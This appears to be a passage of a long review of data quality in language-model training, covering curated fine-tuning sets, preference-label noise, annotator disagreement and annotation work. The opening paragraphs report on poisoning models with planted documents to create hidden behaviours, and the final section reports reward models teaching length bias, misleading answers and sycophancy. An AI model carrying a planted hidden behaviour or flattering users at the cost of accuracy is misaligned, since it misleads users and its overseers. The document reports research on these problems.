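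Further training on clean text still offers some protection. In a separate experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, it slowly weakened a hidden behaviour, at a rate that depended on how the planted text had been mixed in. Anthropic cautions that the number of planted documents needed may not stay constant for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Attackers also have to get their documents into the training data, and the behaviour has to survive post-training.

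The percentage of bad text is therefore a poor measure of this risk, and a filter that looks accurate on average can still miss too much. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of planted examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and they can't rely on ordering more examples to dilute a few bad ones.

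## Small curated sets of example answers

The strong form of the quality claim looks most convincing in supervised fine-tuning, because models trained on small, carefully chosen sets have beaten models trained on sets 50 or 100 times larger. Several experiments suggest that a thousand good examples may be enough. People can check a thousand examples by hand but not a million, and checking matters because a few bad ones can do lasting harm.

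Fine-tuning uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but usually only the answer counts towards the loss. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y_1 to y_T, the loss is

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The model reads the prompt, but training doesn't push it to predict the prompt.

Compute is rarely the main constraint when fine-tuning on example answers. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples in 26 minutes, using 16 graphics processors. A developer who discards most of the available examples is therefore usually hoping to get a better model, not just to save compute. This is reasonable because the model learns to imitate the answers it is trained on, so a rambling answer harms training much as a wrong label would.

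### LIMA and Llama 2

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in total. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, for example, they kept only highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters that didn't use the first person.

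Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These figures include ties, so workers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. LIMA did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset.

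Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange examples for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Varied questions worked better than wikiHow's "how to" questions, but a 16-fold increase in the number of filtered examples made no clear difference.

Adding a few examples could improve a model a lot if they taught it a new format. LIMA's original training examples contained no conversations, and it failed in 15 of 42 conversational turns. After the researchers added 30 sample conversations, it failed in 1 of 46. But LIMA was less robust than commercial models, and responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

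Meta reached a similar conclusion when it built its own chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the team set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and used fewer, better ones from its own contractors, which notably improved the results. The team stopped at 27,540 examples. Examples from different suppliers produced markedly different models, so even paid annotation needed checking. The team also compared 180 human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's own and found that the model's were often just as good, so it moved more of its annotation budget from writing answers to comparing them.

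### Does fine-tuning teach only style?

Zhou and colleagues presented LIMA's success as evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which fine-tuning mainly selects a style of answering.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had a tuned Llama 2 model answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in an answer, they gave the pretrained version the text up to that point and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. The pretrained version ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger differences involved words such as "However" and "Thank", or safety disclaimers, rather than facts.

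This test may make fine-tuning look more superficial than it is, because the pretrained model always continued text that the tuned model had started. Changing one word, such as "can" to "cannot", may also change the rest of an answer. But Lin and colleagues got good answers from pretrained models without fine-tuning by putting instructions and three well-styled examples in the prompt. With strong pretrained models, this method matched or beat the fine-tuned versions in their tests.

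Some of the evidence comes from mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to raise the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program that small can't contain much mathematics, so the ability must have come almost entirely from pretraining.

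Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) present the strongest evidence against the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples and found that accuracy kept rising as a power of the number of examples. About 100 examples fixed most formatting errors, but reasoning errors kept falling as more examples were added.

They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems, then tested both on GSM8K. The LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, comparing their answers under LIMA's grading instructions, preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy only 0.24%. Because the judge overlooked wrong answers to school mathematics problems, its preferences aren't evidence that 1,000 examples are enough for anything beyond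 style. The crowd workers in the original study may have been more careful, but they also judged general helpfulness rather than accuracy on a fixed test.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines a change from tuning as superficial if adjusting only the model's output layer can reproduce it. Such changes were enough to make a model safe and non-toxic, but they left a gap in mathematics and factual accuracy. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that this definition is arbitrary, since other small changes to a model work much better.

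Fine-tuning also seems to be a poor way to add facts. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that forcing new knowledge into a model at this stage makes it more likely to make up facts.

### A thousand examples of reasoning

Reasoning seemed harder to teach with a small set of examples, because a model has to work through a problem over thousands of tokens before it answers. The developers of s1 collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two smaller models could solve. They then drew 1,000 questions across 50 subjects from the remaining 24,496, favouring questions with long reasoning.

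Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples raised its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, from 26.7% to 50.0%. It rose to 56.7% when the developers made the model think for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. For comparison, these are the scores of models trained on different selections from the same pool:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
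|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen examples | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 examples spread evenly across subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Choosing examples carefully clearly helped when the number of examples was fixed. But the full set did about as well as the chosen one, since the difference between 50.0% and 53.3% on AIME is one of 30 problems. The experiment therefore supports only the weaker claim that good data reduces the compute needed, here from 394 hours of processor time to 7. A model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6%, and Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 examples could ever match it.

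In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 problems chosen from tens of millions. It averaged 72.8% on ten tests, compared with 58.3% after training on the 114,000 examples of an earlier OpenThoughts dataset. Training on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, whose solutions are less detailed, lowered the score from 49.9% without fine-tuning to 32.3%. The project's page (GAIR-NLP, *LIMO*, 2025) later reported 44.6% on AIME 2025, so the result wasn't limited to one year's exam. However, the competing datasets differed from LIMO in their sources and subjects as well as their size.

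The OpenThoughts team went on to make its collection both larger and better. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran over 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions and write answers. The table shows models with 7 billion parameters trained on successive versions. LiveCodeBench is a programming test:

| Dataset | Examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
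| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

Size explains only part of this progress. The last version had a fifth more examples but scored almost 15 points higher on AIME 2025, so much of that gain must come from better questions and answers. However, Guha and colleagues also found that enlarging the dataset by having a model write up to 16 answers to each question improved results significantly. When they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each dataset, theirs also outperformed LIMO and a revised version of the s1 set.

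The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) still concludes that structure and quality matter more than scale, and that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough to improve reasoning substantially. This is compatible with the OpenThoughts results, because a substantial improvement can still be far from the best achievable.

### Repeating examples instead of adding more

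Small sets may also do well because developers train on each example several times. LIMA and LIMO used each example up to 15 times and s1 used each one five times, while Olmo 3's developers used each of their more than 2 million examples twice.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, separated repetition from the amount of training. They drew sets of different sizes from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and gave every model 51,200 updates, each on one example. A model therefore saw 51,200 examples once, or 400 examples 128 times, or something in between. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA:

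| Epochs | Examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

In pretraining, repeated text is at best about as good as fresh text. Here repetition was much better, even though the researchers had chosen the learning rate that worked best for a single pass over the largest set. Scores stopped improving around when a model could predict nearly every token of its training answers. By then its loss on held-out examples had risen, which is normally a sign of overfitting. Zhou and colleagues had seen the same pattern in LIMA, whose answers improved as it got worse at predicting held-out ones.

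Kopiczko and colleagues don't claim to know why this happens, but part of the reason is that the models learned to finish their answers. After one epoch, Olmo finished its answer within the 30,000-token limit only 24% of the time, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. That increase is large enough to explain the whole gain in accuracy. If it does, the model mostly learned a format from repetition, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

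The experiment also doesn't show that small sets are better when compute is plentiful, because a developer could repeat a large set too. Olmo's average score rose from 26.1 with 400 examples written by an 8-billion-parameter model to 35.5 with 1,600, with 16 epochs of training in both cases.

### What the small sets depended on

The same small set can help one pretrained model much less than another. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two generations of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on LIMO's examples. The newer one, pretrained on more and better mathematics and code, scored 57.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 10.0% for the older one. The large quantity of data was still there, but in pretraining rather than fine-tuning. They point out that Llama 3 trained on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, about twice as many as Llama 2 used for everything.

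The small reasoning sets also relied on stronger models, though LIMA's answers came mostly from people. Gemini wrote all the reasoning in s1, and DeepSeek-R1 and other models wrote many of LIMO's solutions. When Kopiczko's group used a teacher model with only 0.6 billion parameters, going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised Olmo's score by 0.2 points. But a model with a higher test score isn't always a better teacher. Guha and colleagues got better results with answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on tests.

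Whether the example answers were correct mattered surprisingly little. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 set were right, and none of the methods Guha's group tried for filtering out bad answers helped significantly. Kopiczko and colleagues found that training only on wrong solutions worked about as well as training only on right ones, perhaps because the wrong ones came from harder problems. The way a solution is written seems to matter more. Ye and colleagues compared training on different solutions to the same 500 problems, and well-organised solutions that included checks of their steps led to an AIME score about 15 points higher than bare lists of steps did.

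A small set can still take a lot of work to make, since the developer may have to generate and screen a much larger one first. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) describes this as a major obstacle to making more such data. In *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced the work by judging a problem's difficulty from the first 100 tokens of reasoning. Their method used 91% fewer tokens than existing methods and produced slightly better models.

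How well a small set appears to work also depends on the test. LIMA did well when judges compared whole answers, and s1 and LIMO did well mainly on mathematics and science problems with definite answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a small, highly selective set improved human ratings of Meta's image-understanding models without lowering benchmark scores. A general assistant also needs to write code, use tools, follow unusual instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and a thousand examples can't cover all of these well.

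A small set may be enough if reinforcement learning follows. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), minimal examples that taught only the form of an answer were enough to prepare a 1-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning, which then improved its reasoning. The researchers expect larger models to need even less preparation but haven't tested this.

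## The quality of human preference data

Developers collect comparisons as well as example answers partly because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But people disagree about which answer is better, and sometimes disagree with their own earlier choices. Collecting more comparisons makes up for mistakes if they are random, but not if annotators keep making the same ones.

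### How comparisons become a reward

To learn from people's choices between two answers, the reward model gives each answer a number r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns the gap between two rewards into the probability that an annotator prefers answer 1:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that an annotator will prefer the first. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 4, the chance is 98%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If 73 out of 100 annotators prefer a clear explanation of mortgages to a rambling one, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is ln(73/27), or about 1. Adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, because the predictions depend only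 on the gaps. Most pairs get a single label, so the model has to estimate the gap from similar pairs.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several simplifications in this approach. The model can't represent two answers as equally good when annotators must pick one. It assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which isn't always true of people. It also combines helpfulness, safety and all other qualities into one number.

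### What flipped labels do

Suppose annotators mark the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the pair. If P is the true probability of preferring the better answer, the share of labels that favour it becomes

$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon(1-P)$$

The table shows the effect on a true gap of 1. The last column gives the value of a label for telling two close answers apart, which is (1 − 2ε)² of the value of a clean one:

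| Flipped labels | Share favouring the better answer | Learned gap | Value of a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.78 | 64% |
| 20% | 64% | 0.57 | 36% |
| 30% | 59% | 0.37 | 16% |
| 40% | 55% | 0.19 | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |

Subramanyam and colleagues derived the same 64% figure for wrong labels in a two-way classification task. The better answer keeps the higher reward as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, so a developer with enough comparisons can still learn the right ranking. But when 40% of the labels are wrong, the developer needs about 25 times as many comparisons as with no wrong labels.

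Experiments with artificial noise mostly agree with this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes training on 300,000 comparisons in which random noise made 33.6% of the labels wrong. Performance still improved with more data along the predicted curve, though the fit was looser. The paper suggests that noisy labels may require more comparisons before the trend becomes clear.

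Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average reward gap halved when 16% of the labels were swapped. For one with 2 billion, it halved at 33%. By the formula above, a true gap of 1 would halve at about 24%. Yet with 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the damage.

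Random swaps may understate the harm from real annotators' mistakes, which presumably occur mostly on close pairs. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the models learned almost nothing useful, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm.

The effect of incorrect preference labels on the trained model varies a lot between experiments. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), flipping 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered the win rate of a model trained with direct preference optimisation from 84.5% to 79.6%. In one test from *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), the same amount of label noise lowered the win rate for this training method from 85.4% to 69.8%, but for a more robust method only from 88.2% to 81.6%.

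A developer who knows ε can also correct for it. The method from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) replaces the loss on each pair with

$$\tilde L=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label as given})-\varepsilon\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. Training with it did better than standard training in the original tests, but no better in the HH-RLHF experiment with 40% of labels flipped (79.7% against 79.6%). Dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies chance variation when the flip rate ε is large. Real annotators' error rates also vary from pair to pair.

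### InstructGPT and the value of a second opinion

Agreement was low in these projects from the start. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported that researchers and annotators chose the same text as the best of four 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback, and made the method famous. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the dataset contained at least 200,000 pairs. But pairs from the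 same ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they processed the pairs from each prompt together instead.

The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Members of a separate group, who hadn't taken the screening test or produced any training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Both groups much preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, and the contractors preferred even the version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the model had learned the preferences of a particular group, mainly their contractors and researchers, and not human values in general.

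If contractors disagreed only because of independent mistakes, an agreement rate of 72.6% would mean that each was wrong about 16% of the time. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same rate without any mistakes for pairs of responses whose rewards differ by 1.6, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether contractors were careless or had different tastes.

OpenAI had already compared quality with quantity in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and found quantity more useful. Taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs. A calculation supports that choice. With a slip rate of 16%, three labels on three different pairs are worth about 1.4 clean labels by the measure in the table, while a majority vote of three on one pair is worth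 about 0.74. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the rest but still worth keeping, and excluding the annotators who agreed least with the researchers brought no improvement.

These annotators received training and feedback and were paid by the hour, regardless of speed, and the team dismissed the weakest. It makes sense to keep every label when even the worst ones are fairly good.

### Slips, disagreements and missing opinions

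A slip is a label that the annotator would correct on a second look. One annotator scored the same answer 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. The answer only repeated the prompt, so the annotator had probably not read it properly the first time. Software can cause such errors on a large scale. Wu recounts how a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of AI ratings, went unnoticed for months. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples.

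Other labels conflict because people want different things. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported special privileges for the country's Bumiputera groups and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. The majority label on an answer about this subject would depend mostly on who was in the sample, even if every annotator was careful.

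People also answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply decades of survey research on this problem to AI feedback. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which one person had rated an identical exchange more than once and given scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person had rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

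In 25 of the 44 cases, the annotator appeared to have no real preference. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps seeing it as balanced at first and evasive later. Only four cases looked like failures to read or understand the task, and one looked like a real but unstable opinion. The sample is small and contains only people who had contradicted themselves, so it can't show how common each problem is overall.

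In Wu's experiment, 50 online participants chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer the participant had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. This suggests that asking annotators to justify their choices is a weak check on quality. It doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because the participants had chosen before the swap and couldn't see the two answers side by side afterwards.

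Annotators may also understand the task differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that each may answer consistently, so repeating questions won't reveal the problem. The remedy is to give annotators clearer guidelines.

### Is 39% of HH-RLHF wrong?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of suspect labels in several public datasets. For HH-RLHF it was 39%, or 125,334 of 321,600 samples. They used Cleanlab, an open-source program that looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's confident predictions. In its standard method, a classifier learns to predict the labels and then scores examples it wasn't trained on. For example, if the classifier gives answers labelled good an average 60% probability of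 being good, Cleanlab flags the label of an answer labelled bad that gets a 70% probability of being good.

A flag therefore marks a disagreement between a person and a classifier, and the classifier may be wrong. Pan and colleagues make this more likely by scoring answers individually. Their total of 321,600 is twice the number of comparisons in HH-RLHF's training set, so each comparison apparently became one "good" answer and one "bad" one. If an annotator chose between two good answers, the rejected one was still labeled "bad", and a competent classifier would flag it even though the annotator did nothing wrong.

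The other datasets fit this explanation. The estimate was 48% for SHP, which also consists of comparisons, but only 1% to 6% for three datasets that include ratings of individual answers. Pan and colleagues also note that ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement. The 39% is better understood as the share of labels that are hard to predict from the answer alone than as an error rate.

The HH-RLHF dataset is still noisy. Wu reports that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with its annotators only about 63% of the time, and Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels 56% of the time, not far above chance.

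Newer datasets have similar problems. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five open preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, its scores matched only 70% to 80% of the labels. The exception contained only code, where a missing feature or a syntax error makes the worse answer easier to spot. They then selected pairs from all five based on prompt quality and the reward model's scores. Their selection was 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

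### Twelve million pairs against 290,000

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested quality against quantity most directly in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources, kept 26 million after curation, and used those to train reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

Annotators first checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, and a group of language models labelled a larger set, guided by similar examples that people had already checked. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human ones, and looked for new pairs resembling those it got wrong. They repeated this eight times and accumulated about a million pairs. They then continued without annotators, keeping pairs whose labels matched the reward model's predictions and using language models to judge the rest. A second reward model, trained only on labels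 that people had checked, provided another test.

The comparison of quality and quantity used an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial seed data did not improve the reward model, but scores kept rising as the researchers added curated pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on just 290,000 or so curated pairs, 1.8% of that version, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

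This is good evidence that less data can produce a better model, but quantity still mattered once the data was good. The final 8-billion-parameter model, trained on all 26 million curated pairs, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the older 70-billion-parameter model. Adding rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6. Reversing labels helps only if more of them are wrong than right, which means that many of the rejected labels were consistently wrong, not just noisy.

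The result probably differs from OpenAI's in 2020 because of how the data was labelled. OpenAI's labels came from trained people doing one task. The Skywork team had set aside all the pairs with human labels for the first stage, so the millions added later had other kinds of labels, many from language models. If a labelling model makes the same error every time, more data doesn't cancel it out.

In a smaller experiment, the team tested different ways of labelling, starting from the same seed model:

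| Method | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seed data only | 71.0 | – |
| People who see only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| People who also get a description of the task and guidelines for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| People who also use search engines and AI tools under the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

In a related test, filtering by language models alone added just 0.1 points. Showing those models similar examples with human labels added 0.9.

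The gain of 0.4 for bare human labelling may be due to chance, because each method used a different subset of pairs, and the subsets themselves differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 3.2 is much harder to dismiss. It shows that checking an answer works better than reacting to it, but not that human judgement is better than AI judgement, since these annotators could consult leading AI models and had to use a search engine to check facts. Several of the benchmarks also test whether a reward model can recognise correct answers, where checking should help most, so the gain might be smaller for matters of taste.

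### Should developers filter out disagreement?

Removing unreliable annotators seems like an obvious way to reduce the harm from bad labels. Ghafouri and colleagues tested its effect on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Some pairs of prompts meant nearly the same thing, yet 17% of the ratings for those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 and a reworded version 0.

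The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators therefore reduced noise but also reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A safety model trained on the filtered labels would presumably refuse more prompts.

It is less clear that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything 100 looks perfectly consistent by this measure, so part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the measure itself. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

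The stronger objection to filtering is that it can remove minority views as if they were errors. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians from different ethnic groups and regions to judge answers to questions drawn from local online discussions. Three people judged the three answers to each of 107 prompts and could accept as many as they liked. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the approval of two or more people. Keeping only the most popular answer would discard the others. For example, 1957 and 1963 are both defensible answers to a question about when Malaysia became independent, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963.

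The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The claim that the discarded answers reflect particular local viewpoints therefore depends on the participants' written explanations, some of which do support it. Bradley-Terry training also doesn't discard the runner-up outright, since two answers that split annotators evenly get about the same reward. The runner-up is lost mainly when a developer reduces the votes to one winner before training, or optimizes the language model for even small differences in reward.

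One response to this problem is to model groups of annotators separately. Suppose 80% of annotators give answer A a reward of 3 and answer B a reward of 2, while the other 20% give A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 2. Averaging the rewards favours A, by 2.4 to 2. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chua and colleagues cite, compares the lowest reward that any group gives each answer. It would choose B, because B's lowest reward is 2 and A's is 0.

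Separate models need more data, though. A group that makes up 5% of annotators supplies only 5% of the labels, so its reward model will be less accurate unless the developer recruits more of its members. Developers also have to know that the group has a stable preference to model. Ghafouri and colleagues argue for checking this first by repeating or rewording some questions. They would drop answers that show no sign of an opinion and keep consistent disagreement. This seems better than treating all disagreement as noise or all of it as a difference in values, and it costs only a small share of the annotation budget.

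### Who does this work now

Annotation has moved towards professionals. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off office workers, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people who annotate outside their full-time jobs. Companies such as Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, recruit them for AI developers. Demand is still rising, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, and Mercor is looking for clients among Chinese developers.

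Pay for AI training work varies widely. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a rate of $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer. On December 4, 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card* (AITraining.jobs) showed advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. Workers may not get steady hours at these rates.

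One worker's experience shows how working conditions can affect the data. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article about people who train AI to replace them, describes a writer it calls Katya, who had lost her content marketing work to AI when she saw an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. Mercor required her to install monitoring software and put her on a project with hundreds of others, who wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers. Two days later the project stopped without warning. Her next offer, to rate chatbot conversations, came on a Sunday evening, and the training call began 45 minutes after she signed. Afraid of losing this job too, she worked until she had to sleep.

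Tired annotators working from new guidelines probably make more mistakes, though none of these reports measured the accuracy of the labels. Higher pay may attract people with more expertise, but there is little direct evidence that it improves the labels. Expertise matters most when an answer can be wrong in ways that an ordinary reader wouldn't notice, such as when a contract omits a necessary clause. It matters less for judging tone, and it can't give annotators settled opinions about minor choices such as the wording of a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in annotators' consistency, so developers can't make annotators more consistent simply by hiring a different kind of person.

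The lists of criteria are partly a response to the weakness of quick comparisons. A program can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to describe good work in their fields. One carefully written list can help grade many answers, so a few hours of an expert's time contribute to much more grading than a single comparison would.

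Annotators' use of AI could improve their labels or make them worthless. The Skywork protocol let annotators use AI models to check facts and run code, but prohibited them from relying entirely on a model and held them responsible for the final choice. An annotator who just copies a model's choice provides AI filtering at the price of human labelling, and AI filtering added only 0.1 points in the same research. If many annotators consult the same model, they will also share its mistakes, and collecting more labels won't average those out.

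AI judges aren't a stable substitute for human opinions either. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two answers, then told them they had chosen the one they rejected. Nine of the models almost always objected. But when Wu reported their choice correctly and pressed them to change it, the typical model switched 91% of the time.

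## How annotators' biases become model behaviour

When annotators share a bias, collecting more comparisons makes a reward model learn that bias more precisely. Suppose annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. In 100 such comparisons, the longer answer would usually win between 50 and 70 times, so the reward model might not pick up the bias. In 10,000 comparisons, it would win between 59% and 61% of the time, and the reward model would learn almost exactly the gap in reward that the bias implies, about 0.4. Taking majority votes amplifies the bias. A majority of three annotators would choose the longer answer 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 would choose it 98% of the time.

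Reinforcement learning can then turn a mild preference into a strong habit.

### Length, agreement and persuasion

Length was one of the first biases researchers noticed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which a reward model learned from users' upvotes on Stack Exchange. The language model trained on the reward model's scores wrote longer answers of lower quality. Developers can at least check for this bias, because length is easy to measure.

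Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, is harder to detect. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, but *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) had already measured the behaviour in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered Llama 2's accuracy by as much as 27%, even when the user claimed to be unsure. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on arguments and poems that users claimed to have written.

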